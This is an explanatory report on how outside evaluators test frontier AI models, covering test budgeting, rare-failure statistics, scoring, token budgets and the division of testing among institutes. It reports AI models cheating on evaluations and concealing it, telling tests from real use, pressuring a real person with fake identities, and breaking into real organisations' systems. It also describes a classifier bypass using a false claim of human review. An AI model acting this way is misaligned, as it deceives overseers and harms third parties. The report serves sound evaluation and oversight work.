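Evaluators have good reasons to set aside some time for grave but unlikely risks, whatever the ranking. If a team uses the same guesses for every release, test C will always rank too low to be run, and the team will never learn whether its guess of 2% was about right. Catastrophes also can't be undone, whereas a developer can often fix a moderate fault after release. And if developers know that outsiders never test for a certain risk, they have less reason to prepare for it.

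In the original example, the team could use its 15 spare hours for part of test C. If half the test's hours bring half its value, this raises the total from 11 to 14. Some tests cannot be divided this evenly, because most of the time goes into preparation and the first half produces no results. A fixed reserve would lose more value if it meant giving up test A. The size of the reserve is a matter of judgement, since any calculation would rely on the same uncertain guesses.

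### Help from the developer

A developer can save evaluators a lot of time by telling them how its system works. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company helped the two government institutes attack its "constitutional classifiers", filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic gave the testers design documents for the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and its detailed content rules, including specific requests the system should refuse. It also supplied several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and adapt it to harder ones.

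The testers could see the classifiers' scores as well as whether the system blocked a request. They could therefore tell whether a new wording came closer to getting through, and keep changing it in that direction. Anthropic thought the documents let testers focus on promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses".

The testers found various faults, some before release and some after. They got past the classifiers once by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also found a way to encode harmful exchanges that worked across many requests, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

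In the worked example, if the developer's documents cut test C from 30 hours to 15, the team could run all three tests in exactly 40 hours. Anthropic's account doesn't include how much time its documents saved or compare these testers with others who worked without them. But documents describing the filters would plausibly speed up the search for gaps.

The drawback of using the developer's documents to choose tests is that the developer influences where testers look. A list of known weaknesses steers them toward the kinds of attack the company has already thought of. They will tend to do less testing on parts of the system that the documents barely cover, even if the company is entirely honest.

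The same applies when an evaluator draws conclusions from a developer's information. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR noted, partly from incidents OpenAI had shared, that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this, because it suggested the company would also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on OpenAI's monitoring and on what it chooses to share.

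Testers can limit the developer's influence by writing down their own test ideas before reading its documents and setting aside time to try those ideas. Public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, can also help. Anthropic sees them as a complement to expert teams because they bring in many reports from a wide range of people.

### METR and Claude Opus 5.5

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, was narrow. METR's agreement with Anthropic set the subject in advance as AI research and development. Within that subject, METR tried to assess whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Opus 5.5 was in development.

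METR tested the model's capabilities on five tasks over 10 business days. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested the model's reasoning using a collection of conceptual arguments. METR called the evaluation preliminary. It did not check whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it gave no verdict on alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

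Evaluators may have reason to leave out alignment tests when time is short. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it also concentrated on capability, because it thought current models' limited abilities did more than their alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. METR expected alignment to matter more as models improve, which would weaken the case for leaving it out.

The two claims also need different evidence. Evaluators can learn something about what Opus 5.5 could do for research by giving it research tasks, but they need records of Anthropic's progress to determine whether AI had already sped up the company's work.

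METR was gathering such records at the same time. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it worked at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff saw data on training and internal benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with key employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

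In September, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. The November result does not clearly contradict that claim. Infobae reported that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI alone would account for a pace roughly 1.8 times the old one. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.8 from 2. Still, Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the new report as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

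METR also used its wider access to examine thresholds, which it had left out of the Opus 5.5 evaluation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The longer study was much harder for the public to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers of the November report therefore have to take much more on trust than readers of the September summary, who could see which tasks METR had used.

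### Models judged "similarly safe"

Evaluators and developers can also save time by skipping tests on a model that closely resembles one already assessed. The European Code allows this for some outside testing. After release, a signatory normally has to give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's chain of thought. This requirement doesn't apply to a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Appendix 3.5 makes the same exception for outside evaluations before release.

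The exemption applies to one risk at a time, so a model could be exempt from outside testing for biological weapons and still need it for hacking. The developer has to explain in its report to the EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules, how both the new model and the reference model meet the criteria. The exemption is a sensible way to free scarce experts for models that have changed more, because they would otherwise spend many hours confirming old results.

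Comparing a new model with its predecessor covers only the risks people thought to compare. Suppose the new model matches its predecessor on every biology test but has learned to coordinate hundreds of copies of itself. If nobody has listed coordination as a danger, the matching scores will look reassuring, and outsiders may never get the access they need to notice the new ability.

Samwald and colleagues include some protection against this by requiring developers to identify the risks of each new model and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in their evaluations. But the developer's own staff can do this work, and the exemption removes the outsiders most likely to question their assumptions. The AI Office can ask for more samples of test results, but these will not help much if the developer ran the wrong tests.

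Opus 5.5 was close to Mythos 5.1 in biology and chemistry. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in the public product, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models the company compared. Its similarity to Mythos 5.1 might have justified skipping outside biology tests, but it would have been a poor reason to skip tests of how the model behaves when it can act on a computer. Even when a model qualifies for the exemption, outsiders could spend a day or two testing it without a fixed list of risks to check.

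## What a limited number of tests can and cannot show

A few hundred trials are enough to measure something a model does often, but they will probably miss something it does once in 100,000 requests. Behavior that rare could still occur many times a day once the public is using the model.

### Clean trials and the rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each request, and that the trials are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of one clean trial is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once is therefore:

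1 − (1 − p)^n

Evaluators who have seen no failures need the reverse calculation, which shows how high the failure rate could still be. The usual method is to find the rate p at which n clean trials would happen only 5% of the time, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. This is a 95% upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero.

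| Independent trials | Chance of seeing a 1% behaviour | Chance of seeing a 0.1% behaviour | Chance of seeing a 0.01% behaviour | Upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 63% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Over 99% | 95% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% | 0.01% |

A model that completes 3,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 0.1%. If the public sends it 10 million similar requests a day, that could mean 10,000 failures daily. Evaluators would need 30 million trials without a failure to lower the upper limit to one failure a day.

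Whether a bound of 0.1% is good enough depends on the harm. A developer might accept that rate for rude replies, but not for working instructions for a nerve agent.

Capability tests have the same problem when evaluators want to know what a model can do almost every time. METR publishes time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 99% figure would need many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort it.

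### Repeated and similar trials

Evaluators often run the same scenario several times, and a model that behaves well on the first run will probably behave well on the second. Ten runs of one scenario therefore provide less information than one run each of ten different scenarios. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results of those runs are. It is 0 if results from the same scenario are no more alike than results from different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario gives the same result.

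Suppose a team runs 300 scenarios 10 times each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario, ρ, is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 3,000 trials count as about 545. If none of them fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.55% instead of 0.1%. At 10 million requests a day, that is up to 55,000 failures a day.

The formula describes the uncertainty of an average, so combining it with the rule of three gives only an approximation. Evaluators also have to estimate ρ from other data, such as tests of an earlier model, because results with no failures contain no information about how failures cluster.

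METR's results suggest that ρ can be high. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on each mixed task were 50%, ρ would be about two thirds. METR normally runs each task six times, and with that ρ, six runs give about as much information as 1.4 independent trials.

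Repeats still help evaluators learn how reliably a model does a particular task. But a team looking for rare failures would get a tighter bound from 3,000 different scenarios than from 300 scenarios run 10 times. Good scenarios take time to write, however. A language model can produce variations quickly, but ten versions of the same story with different names will probably be almost as alike as ten repeats.

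A bound applies only to the kinds of input that testers sampled. Three thousand conversations in English without a failure provide very little evidence of how the model will behave in Swahili, or as an agent with access to a company's files. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. That is doubtful for recent models, which researchers writing in METR's *Notes* in November 2026 found increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests.

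### Choosing questions and stopping early

Evaluators can run fewer trials by choosing each question based on the model's earlier answers. If a model has solved several hard problems, the evaluator can skip easy ones, which would reveal little. AISI's *Optimal stopping* points out that this usually requires a bank of tasks whose difficulty is already known, which may not exist for a new safety test.

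A limited number of tests also shows less when models differ in which tasks they find difficult, as they often do. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. An evaluator who skips tasks that earlier models found easy could miss such a weakness.

Evaluators can also keep every question available but stop testing once the result is clear enough. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, argues for replacing fixed-size benchmarks with this kind of sequential testing, because ranking models, choosing one and checking progress during training need different amounts of data. Evaluators have to set the stopping rule in advance, because the score will be biased if they stop as soon as they like it.

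AISI's optstop software ends a test early when the range of plausible scores is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end. In trials on public benchmarks, optstop cut the number of runs by 57 to 97% without affecting the estimated scores.

AISI acknowledges that these savings would be smaller for a test with fewer planned trials. The abstract of the accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a test of 200 items run 10 times each, or 2,000 trials. Saving 57% leaves 860 trials, and saving 97% leaves 60. Many of the runs that optstop skipped were probably repeats that would have added little.

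With 60 trials, at least 140 of the 200 items would not have been run. That is enough to estimate an average score, but evaluators could easily miss a dangerous behaviour that appears on only one item. AISI partly guards against this by having optstop require more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. Under any stopping rule, however, the rule of three still applies, so evaluators who want to show by counting failures that a rate is below 0.1% need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

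### Forecasting rare behaviour

Evaluators can learn more from each trial the model passes by measuring how close it came to failing. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the prompt's "elicitation probability", to predict failures that have not yet happened.

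Their method first estimates this probability, p, for each prompt in a test set and converts it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values. It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, justifies this approach because the largest values in many kinds of data follow this pattern.

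A model's risk depends on all the prompts it receives, not only the most dangerous one. If 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one will is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no individual prompt worked reliably.

They tested the method mainly on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fifty-fold, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off.

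Underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it because it gives false reassurance. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. It was also better at predicting whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, but only on multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

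The forecasts make the strong assumption that test prompts resemble those in real use, so they don't account for attackers who change their approach after seeing what fails. The line depends on only ten points, so one unusual prompt can shift it considerably. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas ten million requests would be more than 11,000 times as many as 900 prompts. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking this directly would be extremely expensive.

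An outside evaluator may have trouble using the method. Most of the experiments relied on the probabilities the model assigned to particular words, which evaluators with black-box access often cannot see. Charnock and colleagues also argue for providing these probabilities because they make capability estimates less noisy. Without these probabilities, evaluators have to estimate p by asking the same question many times. Jones and colleagues did this with at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million answers. In that more realistic experiment, their predictions of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

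Forecasts could still help a team decide where to spend its remaining time. In one experiment, a team had to choose between a cheaper model and a more expensive one to write attack prompts. Following the forecasts led to the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always using the model that was more often the better choice. When the two options' results differed by more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

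### China's fixed sample sizes

Chinese authorities have taken a simpler approach and written sample sizes and pass marks into a national standard. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to generative AI services for the public and lists 31 types of risk, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

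At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. An appendix of reference methods explains how to test this and related requirements:

| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Generated content, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% acceptable |
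| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |

A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough for a pass mark of 90% good answers. If the questions are independent, a model whose true rate of good answers is 88% will pass only about 3% of the time, and one whose true rate is 92% will fail about 1% of the time. The pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, but the questions were chosen to cover risky subjects, so this 10% is not an estimate of how often ordinary answers would be bad.

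Testers learn much less about individual risks from the sample. For 14 of the 31 types, the bank needs only 20 questions each. If the bank contains 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 10 of those 20. Even if the model answers all 10 acceptably, its failure rate on that type could be as high as 26%. (The rule of three gives 30% because it is less accurate for small samples.) A model could also do badly on one type of risk and still pass overall.

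The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky test questions to improve a model and then test it again. If the same questions later appear in the official assessment, the result will be too favourable. The appendix also calls for monthly updates to the assessment's question banks, which should reduce this problem.

Fixed numbers make it easy to compare services and hard for a developer to argue for a smaller test. They suit faults that are fairly common and individually tolerable, as most of the listed risks are. They would be a poor test for a rare catastrophic failure, because 1,000 trials are too few and a 90% pass mark makes no sense.

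### When scoring matters more than sampling

All these calculations assume that evaluators can tell a success from a failure. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. The interval is wide because the data were limited. But changing how cheating was scored raised the estimate at least 24-fold, far beyond the interval. More runs would have narrowed the interval, but they would not have shown which scoring method was right.

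Each way of scoring suits a different purpose. An employer who wants a job done properly should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about hacking might see the model's break-in to the test software as evidence of a relevant ability. METR also thought that the prompts and task wording could affect how often a model cheats, so a different team might have got different numbers from the same model.

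The problem extends beyond METR and this model. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Evaluators are also running out of hard tasks. To estimate a time horizon, METR plots the model's success rate against the time each task takes a human expert, fits a curve, and finds where it crosses 50%. If the model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate that point. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

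Repeating the existing tasks will not solve this, and new tasks are expensive. METR usually pays skilled people to attempt its tasks to find out how long they take. A single attempt at each of 50 tasks that take 100 hours would require 5,000 hours of paid work.

Even a precise benchmark score could overstate what a model can do at work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google showed AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on such benchmarks implied. This makes time horizons a weak basis for predicting how much work a model will take over. They remain useful for comparing models on the same tasks if evaluators treat cheating consistently.

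### Token budgets

The score also depends on how long evaluators let the model work. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and evaluators usually stop an agent after it has used a set number of them. This keeps costs down and makes tests comparable, but an agent that would have succeeded with more tokens may be scored as failing.

AISI and the security company Irregular raised the token limits in tests of hacking ability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. The samples were large enough to show this effect but too small to give precise success rates.

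Later work by AISI measured the effect of token budget on time horizons, using a stricter standard of 80% success. For the leading models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The trend among models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

Low token budgets affect long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. One of its simulated cyberattacks would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model.

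Larger token budgets are affordable for a single run. With a budget of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60, so running 100 tasks 10 times each would cost about $10,000. The returns diminish because each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens brings roughly the same gain as going from 5 million to 10 million, but uses ten times as many extra tokens.

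More tokens do not help with every kind of task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. METR (2026) suggested in July that a score alone is adequate when more spending barely changes it, but that otherwise a measure of ability should account for spending.

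With only a week or two, evaluators could give every task a moderate budget, then rerun unsolved tasks with a much larger one. They could also publish scores at several budgets to show whether scores were still rising at the largest budget. If they were, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### What a success and a failure prove

If a model completes a task once without using a leaked answer or exploiting a bug, that proves it can do the task at least some of the time, no matter how often it fails afterward.

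A failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, run out of tokens, received poor instructions or had a broken tool. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 records of test runs and found both refusals and faults in tool use. A pass rate alone would not have distinguished these from a lack of ability.

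An example with invented numbers shows how much a test's sensitivity matters. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If their test would reveal the ability 90% of the time, finding nothing should lower their estimate to about 2%. If weak elicitation means the test would reveal it only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 15%. Repeating the same weak test will not help much, because whatever hid the ability the first time will probably hide it again. The team would learn more by changing the prompts, repairing the tools or fine-tuning the model.

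The asymmetry is weaker for propensities. One act of sabotage shows that a model will sometimes commit sabotage, but the developer also needs to know how often and in what circumstances. A single case in 3,000 independent trials is compatible with a rate from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540. Evaluators can narrow that range by testing many variations of the scenario in which the sabotage occurred, but the rate they find will apply only to scenarios of that kind.

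## How testing is divided among specialist organisations

No outside evaluator tests a new model for every serious danger. A virologist can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a virus, but probably not whether the model's attack on a computer network was skilful. Developers therefore divide outside testing among government institutes, non-profits and security companies, and agree terms with each separately.

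### Why one evaluator is not enough

People who test a model's capabilities in biology need to know which steps in making a biological weapon most people fail at when they try. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop leading models, suggests that an outside expert could check whether a developer's questions about laboratory work test such a step. General questions about microbiology are easier to write, but a high score on them may only mean that the model has learned what is in textbooks.

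Hacking tests need simulated networks for the model to attack, and experts who can distinguish skill at attacking real systems from skill at solving puzzles. Tests of long autonomous work need tasks that last hours or days, and skilled people to attempt the same tasks for comparison. Researchers who look for deception have to read a model's reasoning closely. Apollo Research (2026) argues that these researchers increasingly also need access to the model's internals, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

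Governments hold classified information about weapons and attackers that is relevant to testing, and only people with security clearances may use it. The Forum acknowledges that developers may lack the data or expertise to test in such areas and considers outsiders particularly helpful there.

The Forum also distinguishes three reasons for bringing in outsiders: to check the developer's own tests, to test the same claims by different methods, and to add expertise or staff that the developer lacks. An evaluator who checks a developer's conclusions has to be free to reject them. A company that builds hacking exercises for the developer's staff to use is closer to a supplier, and its work provides little evidence of whether the developer's conclusions are right.

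### Who tests what in 2026

| Organisation | Type | Main subjects | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US government centre | National security risks | Experts from several agencies, classified settings |
| AISI | UK government institute | Hacking, safeguards, behaviour of agents | Simulated networks, permission to switch off developers' hacking filters |
| METR | Non-profit | Long autonomous tasks, AI research | Comparisons with human experts, non-public company information |
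| Apollo Research | Independent evaluator | Deception, loss of control | Tests of whether models deceive their overseers |
| SecureBio | Independent evaluator | Biology | Its own biology tests |
| Irregular | Security company | Hacking | Test environments that developers can use |

CAISI has agreements with five developers. It announced those with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Meta was not among the five, although it took part in METR's industry-wide assessment that spring.

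The agreements cover testing before release, assessment after release, and joint research. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. According to NIST, evaluators from across government can take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. A department with its own weapons experts can therefore contribute without negotiating with each developer.

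CAISI can also test models in classified environments. This lets its experts use what the government knows about real threats, but the public can't check the results. NIST's announcement mentions neither a minimum period of access nor a duty to publish findings.

National institutes sometimes test models together, and a few of them run most of the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the three joint exercises that the international network of AI safety institutes had published, and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the marking guides.

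Automated scoring differed from human review most often for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan team was well placed to spot scoring errors in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that the team ran any models or controlled the scoring rules.

### One evaluation, from scope to release

An outside evaluation begins with a decision about its scope. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it concentrated on what the model could do in software and AI research. The scope can narrow because the developer offers access for only one purpose, or because the evaluator chooses subjects for which it already has tests.

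The two sides then need a contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that it settle the evaluator's access, independence and legal protection, and the handling of confidential information. Either side can delay the work by refusing a clause. The contract can also cause delays later, because it is hard to foresee all the access an evaluator will need, and any access it doesn't cover may require new permission during a short testing period.

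The developer decides when access begins and which versions the evaluator gets, but a government can also restrict access. In June 2026, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A foreign evaluator could lose access to a model in the same way.

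The evaluator has the most control during the test run, because it chooses the tasks and settings. But METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's own service, and a developer can cut off that kind of access. Anthropic stopped all external hacking evaluations of its unreleased models for part of summer 2026. A contractor can also spoil a result by building a faulty test environment.

The evaluator then writes a draft, and the evaluator's own judgement can change the result more than anyone else's intervention. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended mostly on how METR chose to count cheating.

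OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR could still publish any parts that relied only on information that had since become public. A developer with this right of approval can delay a report by reviewing it slowly, or insist on changes. The developer usually also writes a system card and decides how much of the evaluator's work to include.

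The developer decides whether to release the model. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. The opposite conclusion would have been awkward for OpenAI, but METR could not have stopped the release.

### Duplicated work, leaks and gaps

When several organisations test one model, some of their tests will overlap. Repeating a test is worthwhile if the first result was surprising, important for safety or close to a danger threshold, and the Forum says outside assessors usually concentrate on such results. Otherwise, duplication wastes the time of scarce experts and the developer's staff. Evaluators also lack common technical standards and design their studies differently, so two tests of the same ability may be too different for one result to confirm or contradict the other.

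Each additional evaluator is also another possible source of leaks. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers working on an unreleased model may see the model's outputs, and staff refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in conversations where everyone knows which model they mean. METR warns employees that they can reveal information by saying they *don't* have access to a model, or by betting on prediction markets about subjects they have inside knowledge of. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

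These precautions make coordination harder. An evaluator who finds that a model exploits a certain kind of broken task may be unable to warn another team that is about to use similar tasks. The developer talks to both and can pass the warning on, but only if it recognises that the finding matters to the other team.

Dangers can also fall between two evaluators' remits. During a hacking test at AISI in July 2026, an agent created fake online identities and used them to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. A team that recorded only whether the agent had solved the hacking exercise would have missed this deception, and a team that specialised in deception might never have given the agent a hacking task. AISI's security staff noticed it because unusual data was leaving the test system.

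### Tests that reached real organisations

AISI's incident was one of several in 2026 in which models under test acted against real people or organisations. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. At least two of the organisations had not noticed the access.

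All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies and a configuration error. Neither company knew until Anthropic's review in July, although the earliest incident dated from April.

A much larger search, of about 481 million transcripts, found one more case, bringing the total to four. It dated from January, but nobody found it until August, according to TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic reported that the same partner had built all four evaluations. One supplier's mistake can therefore affect many tests, and sharing the work makes it easy for each side to assume the other has checked the set-up. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have checked the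 environments before the tests and read the records more thoroughly afterwards. It decided to handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

AISI's incident, by contrast, arose after the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters to measure the models' full capabilities. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so there were far fewer than 19 independent events.

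In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise look impossible by permitted means. AISI thought this might have led agents to try other methods, but agents also went beyond the exercise in some runs with correct instructions.

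UK AISI has since changed its protocols. Its staff must now justify internet access for an evaluation instead of allowing it by default, and it is building finer controls into its simulated networks. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and extra checks that each task can be solved within the rules. Future evaluations will be designed on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. UK AISI has also been auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

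A second testing organisation reported more cases involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the day AISI disclosed its incident, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed external hacking evaluations under stricter conditions. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to isolate the tests by default, verify the set-up before each evaluation, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor runs as they happen. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The new checks seem well worth having, but they will leave an evaluator with a one-week window less time for testing.

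Both AISI and Anthropic planned to have METR review their incidents independently. But the field is small, and METR has ties to both organisations. It is a partner of AISI and depends on Anthropic for access to models.

### Who approves the report

METR has accepted different publication terms for different engagements. Its agreements for the industry-wide report of May 2026 gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI no right to approve the text, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But a month later, it needed OpenAI's approval for the post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

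The companies still had considerable influence over the May report. Each could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public, so readers cannot know whether another company started and then withdrew. Participants could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR promised to mention a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Several details that supported METR's main claims were removed without any note in the text.

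METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to seek their approval. It made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

| Term | GPT-5.6 Sol post, June 2026 | Industry-wide report, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company approval of the text | Required | Not required |
| Control of non-public information | OpenAI could block its publication | Each company could remove or anonymise its own |
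| Changes after review | None to conclusions or tone | Minor edits and additions |

The May terms protected METR's conclusions better than the GPT-5.6 Sol terms did, because no company could veto the whole report. But a company that disliked the direction of the work could still withdraw its evidence before publication, which might have left METR with too little to support a conclusion. METR reported no interference under the GPT-5.6 Sol terms, despite their weaker protections.

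### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, the standard by Stosz and colleagues, sets minimum operating conditions for an independent evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025, and METR contributed to it. Apart from enough time, the conditions that Adan and colleagues describe concern access, computing power, freedom of analysis and openness about methods:

- Evaluators need at least open-ended access to the model, so that they can put their own questions to it. Access to its internals is better.
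- They need enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, as well as to run a fixed list once.
- They must control the scope of the evaluation, its methods and the way they present the results.
- They must be open about how they reached their conclusions.

METR had more than the minimum access to GPT-5.6 Sol, since it could use a version without the usual safeguards and read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's right to approve METR's post is harder to reconcile with METR having control over how its findings are presented, although METR understood that OpenAI would review it only for confidential material.

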